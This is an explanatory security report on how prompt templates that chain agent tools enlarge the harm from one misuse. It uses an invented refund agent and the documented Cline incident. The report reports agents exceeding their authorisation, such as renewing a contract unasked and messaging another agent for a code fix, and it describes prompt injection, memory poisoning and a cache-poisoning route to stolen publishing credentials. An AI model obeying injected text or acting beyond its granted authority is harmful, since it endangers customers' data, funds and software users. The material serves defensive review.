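# Prompt templates that chain several tools: analysing and limiting the damage from a single misuse

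## What tool-chaining prompt templates are and what blast radius means

A prompt template is a stored set of instructions for a language model, with blanks to fill in at the time of use. Many templates only produce text, such as a summary or a draft letter. A tool-chaining template is given to a model that can also operate other software, so one command from a person or a timer makes the model read data, look things up, change records and send messages, one step after another.

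Starting a template runs its whole series of tool calls, so one fault near the beginning, whether caused by an attacker or by mistake, can corrupt everything after it. Security engineers call the harm that a single fault can do its blast radius, and anyone deciding whether to release a template has to estimate it.

### Agents and tool calls

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum's working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. For a security review, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop, reading each result before its next step.

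The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the instructions, the material gathered so far and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to look up a customer or send text to an address. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the material and sends the updated material back to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

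So the model never accesses a database or mail server directly. Every action passes through the harness, which is why the Forum regards the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent. Isolation depends on the environment in which the agent runs and the controls around it.

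Because of the loop, nobody fixes the order of the steps in advance, either. A conventional invoice program applies its rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent doing the same job can interpret an unclear invoice, pick another tool and continue. This flexibility provides most of the agent's value, but it also causes much of the difficulty in reviewing it.

### What a template adds

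A template stores a request to an agent, so a person doesn't have to phrase it each time. The same chain of steps can then be started repeatedly, often by someone who has never read the template. A run is one execution of the chain from start to finish.

The main standard for such templates is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets programs called servers offer tools, data and prompt templates to AI applications. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month.

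The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls its templates prompts. Its specification defines a prompt with a unique name and four optional fields: a display title, a description, icons and a list of arguments. The arguments are the template's blanks. They have no types, as the Model Context Protocol guide to servers explains, and every value is sent as plain text, so a blank meant for an order number will also accept a paragraph of prose unless the server checks it.

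An application needs two requests to use a prompt. The first, `prompts/list`, returns the definitions of the prompts that a server offers. The second, `prompts/get`, names one of them and supplies its arguments. The server inserts the arguments and returns finished messages, which the application adds to the model's conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a prompt named `code_review` with one required argument, the code. Its entry in the list contains a title and a one-line description. The sentence that the model will read appears only in the reply to `prompts/get`, and that reply can also contain images, audio or whole documents.

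The specification describes prompts as "user-controlled", which is easy to misread as a safety property. The current text clarifies that the phrase refers to who decides when to use a prompt, and that the server defines the content. The November edition of Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the same interaction without that clarification. The user's control over timing is also only a convention, since the protocol prescribes no particular interface and lets developers start prompts in other ways.

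None of the five fields states which tools the model will call. A meal-planning tutorial on the official Model Context Protocol blog shows the consequence. The user only opens a menu, selects the meal planner and picks a cuisine from a drop-down list. The server returns a written instruction and the developer's own recipes for that cuisine. The model then produces a seven-day plan and a shopping list, and a small thermal printer prints the list.

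The instruction in that example contains five numbered requests. The fifth, "Print Shopping list", doesn't name a printing tool. The printer belongs to a different server from the one that supplied the recipes and the prompt, and the model can use it because the application is connected to both. The tutorial presents this as an advantage because a developer could swap the printer for email or the note-taking service Notion. It also suggests starting prompts on a schedule or by a signal from another program, and extending the chain until it places the grocery order. The template would then spend money as well as use paper, but its definition would still have the same five fields.

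In a larger example from MCP's guide to servers, a user selects "Plan a vacation" and fills in the cities, dates and budget. The model then makes six tool calls across three servers: it searches for flights, searches for hotels, checks the weather, books the trip, adds it to a calendar and sends an email. The travel server asks the user to confirm the booking. But that server alone supplied the prompt, which led the model to use tools on the other two.

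A reviewer who reads only the template therefore cannot know what it is able to do, because that depends on what else the application has connected that day. Model Context Protocol (2026) takes the same view in a March post, arguing that because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, the risk profile belongs to the session rather than to any single server. Some other template formats do have a field that lists permitted tools, though the strength of that restriction varies.

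Those other formats matter because few organisations use MCP prompts alone. A slash command is a template that a user starts by typing a slash and a short name. It may come from an MCP server or from a file in a project. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when a task seems to need it. Software teams also put AI steps into their build pipelines, where a new bug report or a proposed code change starts the agent with no person present. Office products have their own variants, such as the agents in OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which combine stored instructions with attached files, memory, connected apps, schedules and triggers. For a security review, all of these are stored text that starts a chain of tool calls.

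### Prompt injection and the other kinds of misuse

The fault that security researchers discuss most is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes it to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that lead the recipient's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

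This can work because, in the loop, the harness adds each tool result to the same material that holds the instructions, and the model reads all of it as text. The Forum traces the problem to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Developers train models to respect the difference, which makes mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

Attacks vary widely in how often they succeed. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu describe a shift from blunt commands planted on web pages to messages that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One such email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT, but those tests covered only one message and one user request, so the figure is not a general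 success rate. Shadwell and Spânu also report that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that success rates keep falling as models improve but are not zero. A reviewer does better to assume that some attack will eventually get through and to work out what it could then do.

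Misuse here means the single fault that starts the harm. Two of the four kinds are injected text and a malicious user. The Forum classes hostile user input as "direct" prompt injection, but this report treats it separately because the user already has permission to start the template. A control that separates outside data from the user's instructions does nothing when the instructions themselves are hostile.

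The template itself may also change, because whoever controls the server controls its text. An MCP server can notify applications when its list of prompts changes, but a new instruction behind an unchanged name and description doesn't alter that list. A review of last month's text therefore doesn't show what the template contains today. Tools present a similar problem. As the Forum points out, a compromised tool can run malicious code and also feed hostile text directly into the model's context.

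The model can also cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody authorised the agent to sign one. The company would have acquired a commitment it never decided on, even though each separate permission was in order.

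"Misuse" here includes honest mistakes, because a payment system receives the same refund request whether the cause was a hostile email, a dishonest employee, a tampered template or a model error. A limit in the payment system works against all four causes, whereas a filter for injected text addresses only one.

### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's enterprise guide offers three measures for comparing agents. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

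The guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. This agent can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider, so its reachable surface is broad. Suppose the company adds an approval point just before sending, where the run stops until a person or an independent system allows the next action. By then the agent has already read the sensitive record, and the approval doesn't cover other permitted routes by which the contents might get out. If the agent can also write to a page that outsiders can see, for instance, it can still disclose the record without approval, and the maximum completed effect is hardly smaller than before. OpenAI advises limiting both the access to data and the outbound effects.

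On a natural reading, the second and third measures also differ when approval is weak. The maximum completed effect counts only what happens before the next independent decision, while the blast radius also includes whatever a careless approver lets through. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, so a template can have a small maximum completed effect but a large blast radius.

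Only enforced controls should count towards either. A template instruction that forbids large refunds depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead, and OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". A refund limit enforced by the payment system applies regardless of what the model has read. The Forum similarly says that an injection that does little inside a tightly confined agent with narrow permissions could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

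For a first estimate of blast radius, Clinton multiplies scope by severity. Scope ranges from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly through an annoyance and a data exposure to a true incident. Blast radius is the harm if the misuse occurs, regardless of how likely it is. A reviewer who lowers the estimate because an attack seems far-fetched is confusing harm with likelihood, which need to be assessed separately.

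Clinton also describes a case in which the worst-case estimate grew. Anthropic had built an agent to help with incidents in its production systems. The agent could read logs, use Slack and draft documents, and the worst outcome its reviewers could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then found the root cause and, before any human was present, used Slack to ask a second agent for a code fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton describes the new worst case as a code change containing a production log line. The harm was small, but the original estimate had missed a route that the Slack permission allowed. Clinton recommends limiting an agent's access and actions rather than relying on beliefs about what the current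 model can do.

### The refund template

Shadwell and Spânu compare an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it has other systems cap the refunds that one customer can receive. The following example gives that job to an agent without most of the caps. The shop and its figures are invented, and the figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. Each night a schedule starts the template, and the agent works through the day's support tickets.

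| Step | What the agent's access allows | What happens on an ordinary night |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Reads new tickets written by customers, each ticket once | 40 tickets |
| Look up customers | Reads any of 50,000 customer records with one credential | Looks up customers who wrote in |
| Give refunds | Refunds up to $500 per call | 12 refunds totalling $480: eleven of $30 and one of $150 |
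| Send email | Writes to any address | Replies to customers who wrote in |
| Update notes | Writes to a notes page that the harness loads at the start of the next run | Leaves remarks for the next run |

The tickets are an untrusted source, meaning an input that someone outside the organisation's control can write. Clinton similarly treats content as untrusted if an attacker could plausibly write or alter it. Three of the five steps (the refunds, the emails and the notes) are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something, spend money or send information out. The run has no approval point, so everything the agent can do with these tools before morning counts towards the run's maximum completed effect.

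The two right-hand columns differ widely. If every ticket comes from a different customer, a night's work needs 40 records, or 0.08 per cent of those the credential can access. The limit on a single refund is $500, slightly more than the agent normally pays out in a whole night. The agent's replies go to customers, but the email tool accepts any address. There was probably a sensible reason for each of these permissions. For example, a developer who cannot predict which customers will write would naturally give the agent access to all the records. Ordinary nights are a poor guide to the worst one, so the worst case has to be calculated separately.

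Injected text can enter this template through any of the 40 tickets. Someone could also change the stored instructions, or a simple error could refund a customer $300 instead of the $30 owed. A malicious user is less of a concern than usual because the template runs on a schedule, unless staff can also start it by hand.

Any of these faults can persist through the notes page. The agent writes the page after reading customers' tickets, and the harness loads it the following night before the first new ticket. If the agent copies a hostile sentence from a ticket into the notes on Monday, that sentence will already be in its context when Tuesday's run begins. Someone who searches Tuesday's tickets for the cause won't find it, because the sentence came from a ticket in Monday's run. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning when it is deliberate, and warns that an agent can keep acting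 on a false premise long after the original source is gone.

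## How a chain of tools makes one misuse worse

The notes page lets one hostile ticket affect two nights instead of one. Stored notes are one of seven ways a chain of tool calls makes a single misuse do more harm than a single bad call could. The amplification factor is the worst-case harm from one misuse of the template divided by the worst-case harm from one call of the tool concerned. One call of the refund tool can cost the shop at most $500. If one misuse could produce ten refunds of that size, the amplification factor would be 10.

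This ratio measures only the size of the harm. A chain also affects how likely the harm is, because every step the harm depends on has to work. That likelihood needs a separate calculation.

### Combined authority

In the refund template, the lookup tool can read 50,000 customer records, and the email tool can write to any address. Neither tool can leak a record on its own, but an agent with both can read a record and mail it to a stranger. Someone who reviewed each tool separately would miss this leak because it requires both tools.

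Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that when a forbidden result requires several capabilities at once, two agents may be able to reach it together even if neither can alone. He also found such joint requirements in 42.6 per cent of multi-tool runs from two public datasets. Most of those runs were presumably harmless, since people connect tools in order to combine them. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that tool calls which each look harmless can add up to serious harm.

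In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how often dangerous pairs occur in practice, using 1,520 agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry. The 651 skills that passed an individual check form 211,575 possible pairs. A scanner compared each pair with ten risky combinations, such as reading files plus sending data over the network, and 22.25 per cent matched at least one. A human auditor then examined 200 of the matches and judged only 18.2 per cent to be real risks, weighted by how common each combination was. For file reading plus network access, 2 out of 20 were real risks. A reviewer who lists combinations this way should expect mostly false alarms, along with some real risks that no check of single tools would find. The pair in the refund template looks like a real risk, because the agent reads strangers' text in the same run in which it can open any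 record and write to any address.

The same team tested whether a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more willing to do harm. They kept one harmful request fixed, changed only the installed skills, and ran six models three times each with each setup. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. So the combination of skills determines what a model can do, but whether it acts on a given request depends on the model. A reviewer can control only what the model can do, because its willingness can change with the next version.

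Tests of whole applications also suggest that many vulnerabilities depend on combining tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Its method looks specifically for chains, so the share of all vulnerabilities that need several tools may be lower.

### Propagation from one step to the next

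Because each step depends on earlier results, a false claim in a ticket can affect which customer record the refund agent opens, how much it refunds and what its reply promises. The payment system receives an ordinary refund request and cannot detect that the reason behind it was false. *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a guide from NVIDIA's security staff, recommends treating every action an agent system takes after untrusted data enters it as potentially under an attacker's control.

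The effect is especially strong when an early step makes a later one look safe. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) gave five models 401 chances each to install a harmful add-on. On average, the models installed it 1.1 per cent of the time. When another skill had first produced a favourable security review, the average rose to 83.9 per cent, ranging from 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for two other models. A customer record marked "trusted" might similarly make a dubious refund look justified.

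Warnings seem to survive being passed between agents less well than endorsements do. In the experiments in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly noticed that a task lacked a required approval, and a second agent acted on a handoff note about it. When the note contained the full finding, the second agent never took a forbidden action. Several rounds of summarising weakened or lost the requirement in 97.2 per cent of cases, and the second agent then took a forbidden action in 31.9 per cent. Some notes still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

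The second agent in those experiments couldn't see the original policy, whereas the refund agent can see its instructions all night, so the result applies mainly to what the refund agent writes for the following night. "Pay this customer nothing until the fraud team answers" could become "the fraud team has questions about this customer", and a later run could read that and still pay the customer.

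Ordinary mistakes can also propagate without any attack. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and the account kept that name. The agent then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

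The same study covers 95 failed runs. In the median run, the error entered after 18 per cent of the steps. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate. The sample excludes successful runs, so it misses any case where an agent noticed its error and recovered.

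### Repetition over a list

The refund template works through a list of tickets. A false statement in one ticket may affect only that customer, but a fault in the instructions or the notes affects every ticket that night. An error that turns one $30 refund into $300 costs the shop $270. If the same error affects all eleven $30 refunds on an ordinary night, it costs $2,970, and every payment is still below the $500 limit.

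That limit applies to each call, but nothing limits the number of calls. The agent could keep issuing refunds until something stops the run, including repeat refunds to the same customer and refunds to customers who never asked for one.

A list also gives an attacker more attempts. Suppose someone files 40 tickets, each with a 1 per cent chance of misleading the agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Xie and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that at least one of the many possible paths through a set of skills ends in harm. They present it as an accounting approximation and do not claim that real failures are independent.

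### One approval for the whole sequence

When someone at the shop scheduled the refund template, they approved every later nightly run, including runs on tickets that nobody had written yet. Even if an employee started the template by hand each evening, they would still approve the run before the agent had read anything.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, argues that before authorising a run, an operator needs a limit for it, calculated from quantities already written down. The refund template has no such limit. Its owner knows the limit for one refund and the total for an ordinary night, but neither is a limit for the whole run.

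Asking for approval at each step helps less than it might seem. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on controlling the side effects of agents, points out that whether a message should be sent can depend on evidence from several earlier steps. An approver who sees only the final email, with its polite reply and an address, can't tell whether the personal details in it belong to the recipient. The approver would also need to see which record the agent opened.

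A correct approval can still lead to the wrong change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice owner who asks to change the invoice's status from pending to paid. The agent forms a valid request, the connector passes it on and the database reports success. Each part works correctly, but none compares the lasting change with what the owner approved.

Agents can also mistake advice for approval. Xie and colleagues gave ten models 118 risky decisions. On average, the models approved 15.7 per cent of them when given unrelated background material, and 34.0 per cent when given an assessment from an earlier step that sounded like authorisation but granted none. The effect varied widely between models, and one, GPT-5.4, became slightly more cautious.

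### Stored state, shared templates and irreversible steps

Stored results other than the notes page can also carry a fault into different workflows. If the shop's accounting software reads the list of refunds at the end of the month, it will treat a fraudulent refund as a legitimate one. If a customer replies to a misleading email, the reply comes back to the agent as a new ticket. Wu and colleagues name files, database records, search indexes and caches as common carriers between tools.

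*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an injected command stayed in an agent's memory and set off a destructive tool call in a later session. An estimate of the damage therefore has to include what other workflows do with the stored results, as well as the harm done before the run ends.

Sharing a template can spread one fault to many users at once. This does not yet apply to the refund template, because only one shop uses it. If a software supplier offered it to 200 shops, a bad sentence introduced by error or tampering could affect all of them on the same night. Each shop's payment limit would protect that shop, but no limit would apply to the shops' combined payments.

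*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that public marketplaces distribute tens of thousands of skills. Wang, Qian and colleagues examined a sample from ClawHub in which one skill for Apple's Notes application had 31,394 downloads but only 1,302 recorded installations. Installations are the better figure for estimating harm, since a downloaded skill does nothing until an agent loads it.

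Some steps are also final before anyone can check them. The shop can't recall an email once the mail server sends it. It may recover some wrong refunds by asking for the money back, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Because the template runs at night, the first employee to look in the morning finds every step complete.

Resetting the agent doesn't undo these effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

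A reset can add to the damage. The same paper warns that in current systems a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Payment software often uses a key attached to each request to catch duplicates. But a restored agent writes a new request, and a key derived from the old one may not match it.

### The chance that the sequence finishes

A harm that needs five steps occurs only if all five work. If each step works with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all five work with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. At 0.95 per step, the probability is about 0.77, roughly 4.6 times as high. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real refund workflow. But the reliability a developer wants for honest runs can also help a misuse to finish.

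A template's effects on the size of the harm and on the likelihood of success multiply. Suppose a template makes the possible harm ten times as large and raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.7 to 0.95. The expected harm per attempt then rises by a factor of about 46. The amplification factor would be only 10, since it compares the worst cases, not their likelihood.

An agent in a loop can often retry a failed step, which makes the whole chain more likely to finish. If a step works with probability 0.7, one independent retry raises that to 0.91. Five such steps then finish with probability 0.62 instead of 0.17.

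This all assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose each of five steps works in 70 per cent of runs. If they all work in the same runs, for example because the attack either convinces the model completely or fails at once, the sequence finishes with probability 0.7. But at least one step could also fail in every run, so that the sequence never finishes. Independence gives 0.17, which lies between these extremes. At 0.95 per step, the possible range is only 0.75 to 0.95, so the independence assumption matters less when every step is reliable.

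*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on ordinary work by giving 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. On the longest chains, the models succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Part of that gap probably comes from the grading, which passed a chain if the final result was right and any earlier steps it depended on were done. An agent could therefore skip some subtasks, and the median passing run on clean, full-length chains used only 14 calls.

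They also found that, on the chains left after they removed suspect tasks, 77 per cent of the failed runs had brought the software to the correct final state and failed only when delivering the answer. This result is more worrying for a security estimate, because a misuse succeeds once the refund goes through, even if the report about it is badly formatted. A template's failure rate on honest tasks can therefore overstate how often a harmful sequence would fail.

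The jump from 1.1 to 83.9 per cent after a favourable review is more direct evidence of dependence between steps. A tester who tried the installation alone would have put its probability near zero and concluded that the whole sequence was almost impossible. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and testers can measure those probabilities only by running the connected chain.

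Dependence between steps can also make a chain less likely to finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines how a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It estimates that something similar occurred in about 20 to 48 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. This could ruin an attack as easily as an honest task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting model rather than an established law. It suggests that tasks tend either to go fine or to derail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict reliably.

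A reviewer can use these probabilities to decide which of two templates to fix first. The worst-case estimate should leave them out and assume that the sequence finishes.

### Whether the template itself adds anything

A sceptic could reply that the tools cause all of this harm. An agent with the same lookup, refund and email tools could do the same damage without a template, and with a written sequence the reviewer at least knows what to expect.

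Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. NVIDIA's guide also places most of the risk in the tools. Xie and colleagues tested 150 cases in which one skill found a target and another acted on it. Harmful outcomes were close to zero with only one of the skills or neither. With both skills, nine models produced the harmful outcome in an average of 33.6 per cent of trials when the task was described neutrally, and 35.9 per cent when the request spelled out the sequence. On average, adding the second skill mattered far more than writing down the order, although for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the explicit order raised the rate from 30.0 to 41.9 per cent.

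So the text of a template may add little to what an agent can reach, or even to the chance that it combines its tools, but the way people use templates adds more risk. Someone who types a request each day decides each time whether to start, and can stop after a strange answer. The refund template starts by itself and works through every ticket, and the shop must grant all the permissions in advance so that it can run at night. An agent with the same tools but no stored template could do equal harm in one session, but somebody would have to start it, and a bad instruction in that session wouldn't automatically run every night or in every shop.

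A fixed sequence of tools is easier to analyse only if neither the input nor the model can change it. NVIDIA classifies systems by what decides the next step. In a deterministic workflow, software follows a set order, so a reviewer can trace every flow of data. If the model can choose only at set branching points, there are more paths, but still a finite number. Once the model can freely choose tools and repeat steps, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, and listing them all is generally impractical. NVIDIA stresses that more autonomy makes a system harder to predict, but not necessarily more dangerous.

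The condition is that code enforces the order. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 11 public skills in which following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly, such as checking a legal agreement before sending patient data to another company. Four models that received the skills as written text satisfied between 26.2 and 54.0 per cent of the requirements on average. The researchers then converted the same skills into programs that enforced the order and left only questions of meaning to the model, and adherence rose to between 96.4 and 100 per cent. Another language model scored adherence, but against requirements that human experts had reviewed.

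Most templates are written as text, which the agent doesn't have to follow. According to *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent with a written skill may choose other tools, change the order or build a different workflow for the same goal. The refund template belongs in NVIDIA's most autonomous class, even though it looks like a fixed list of five steps. An agent with five tools can make ten calls in 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, different sequences, and it makes many more than ten calls on an ordinary night.

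Even if the shop moved the order of the tool calls into code, the analysis would be only partly complete. Each ticket might then have just two paths, one with a refund and one without. On both, the agent would still have to read a stranger's text before acting, and the model would still choose the refund amount and the wording of the reply unless code fixed those too. A reviewer could work out where untrusted text can go, but not what the model will do with it. While the order exists only as text, a reviewer has to assume that the agent can call all five tools in any order and any number of times.

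## Two documented cases: a hijacked triage workflow and an automated intrusion

The refund template is invented, but attackers have already used chains like it. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, after a weakness in one of Cline's automated workflows had exposed its publishing credentials. The workflow was at risk because the company's own agent read text written by strangers. A few months earlier, Anthropic had caught a group of hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. These attackers gave the agent its instructions themselves.

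### How authority spread at Cline

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a site where software teams store and discuss their work. Anyone with an account can open an issue there (a bug report or a request). On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started an agent to sort each new issue and write a first response. The agent was Anthropic's Claude, running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reproduces the workflow's settings in *Clinejection*. The workflow's stored prompt had a blank for the issue's title, and the agent's tools included a command shell, file editing and web access. Anyone who opened an issue could therefore put text into the instructions of an agent that could run programs.

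The agent's formal permissions were modest. According to *Post-mortem* (Saoud Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, the workflow could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. Khan writes that the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Cline's Claude account. A reviewer would probably have objected to the agent's shell access, but might still have expected nothing worse than a stolen key and some vandalised issues.

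An attacker could do much more damage through the build cache, a store of software components that GitHub keeps so that later jobs start faster. Workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, and they can write to it even if nobody set them up to use it. The triage workflow therefore shared a cache with the nightly release, which built and published a preview version of Cline. Someone who controlled the triage job could replace components in the cache, and the nightly job would later load them and run the attacker's code in the same environment as the publishing credentials. Khan adds that a November 2025 change to GitHub's rules for clearing old cache entries made such a replacement much easier.

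Willison (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that keeping the publishing secrets out of the triage workflow limited what an injection could do there. But the agent didn't need the secrets, because it only had to alter something that a more powerful workflow would load without checking. The notes page in the refund template could be used in the same way. Even if the shop took the refund tool away from the agent that reads tickets, a hostile ticket could still lead to a refund if a second agent with that tool loaded the same notes.

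Tests that only simulate the tools can easily miss attack routes of this kind. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tried 69 possible routes in real GitHub workflows, and 14 worked. They then tested the same 69 in three simulators. The best detected 4 of the 14 and the other two detected none, largely because a simulated job lacks the files and credentials that a real job leaves on its machine.

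The nightly job's credentials were also enough to publish to ordinary users. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, and Cline published its preview and production extensions under one identity. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, a credential can cover a single package, but Cline used the same package for preview and production releases of its command-line tool.

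### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline, without success. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed token.

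The next day an anonymous writer told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. He forwarded the message to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old credential, but one token still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. This release matched the previous one except for its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent.

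Rizwan writes that by 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version and deprecated the bad one. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) puts the deprecation at 11:30. Either way, the bad version was available for about eight hours. The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for this kind of attack. Neither the post-mortem nor the advisory gives a count. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of people affected could be far lower than 4,000.

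Opinions differ on how serious this was. The advisory rates the severity as low, and Plate (2026) of the security firm Endor Labs agrees that the overall impact was low. Rizwan calls the added software benign, but Likhith replies that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to files and commands, which makes it a useful foothold for an attacker.

"Low" seems to describe the resulting harm fairly, since nobody has reported any theft of users' data, but it would underestimate the blast radius. The same token could have published a program that stole passwords, and until 9 February the exposed credentials also covered the editor extension. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations. Its staff later checked every release from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised one, so it was mostly the attacker's choice that kept the incident from growing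 far beyond 4,000 downloads.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Many retellings merge Khan's research with the attacker's work. Khan ran his tests on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Claude account. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury later reconstructed the attacker's activity from a public archive of GitHub events.

| Step in the chain | What Khan showed | Evidence about the attacker |
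|---|---|---|
| An issue title leads the agent to run a program | It worked in every test on his copy | An account that no longer exists opened such an issue on 28 January |
| The triage job alters the shared cache | He explained the route, and had used the method on other projects | Nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February |
| The attacker copies credentials from the nightly job | He explained the route | An anonymous writer claimed on 10 February to hold working credentials |
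| Someone publishes an unauthorised version | He did not attempt this | Cline and the advisory confirm the release of 17 February |

The entries in the right-hand column fit together well, but some of the links between them are inferences. The archive shows that someone opened the issue, but not that Cline's agent obeyed it. The failed nightly jobs match a trace left by Khan's published tool for cache attacks, though he says it is unclear whether the intruder came in through the triage workflow. Nobody has publicly identified the person who published version 2.3.0. Rizwan refers only to "a third party", while Bargury attributes the whole chain to the deleted account with high confidence. Bargury suspects a bug hunter because the account had tested another company's practice repository the day before.

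The hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan published his article, so the article can't have prompted it. His tests may have, because his copy of the repository was public and Bargury found that the attacker's issue title closely resembled the issue titles in it.

### How common the pattern was

Cline's mistake was of a known type. *PromptPwnd*, written by Rein Daelman for Aikido Security, describes this type as a workflow that puts an outsider's text into the prompt of an agent whose tools and credentials are powerful enough to leak secrets or change the project. Aikido reports finding the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. In a private copy of that repository set up with test credentials, a hostile issue led the agent to post the credentials publicly. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

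Aikido sells scanners that look for this fault, so it has a commercial reason to present it as widespread. The figure of "at least 5" companies is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Aikido examined. Daelman concedes that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to an attack, and that some could be attacked only by someone who already had a collaborator's permissions.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI components, from 10,792 repositories. Their scanner flagged 519 possible flaws, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. The 496 confirmed flaws come to roughly 37 per thousand workflows, though the true rate could be higher because checking flagged cases doesn't reveal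 flaws the scanner missed.

So this scanner found no flaws in most such workflows, but there are a great many of them. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found that Claude's component alone was referenced in about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub. At the same rate, those files would contain more than a thousand flaws. This is a rough guess, because the two samples differ and maintainers may have since fixed some of the flaws.

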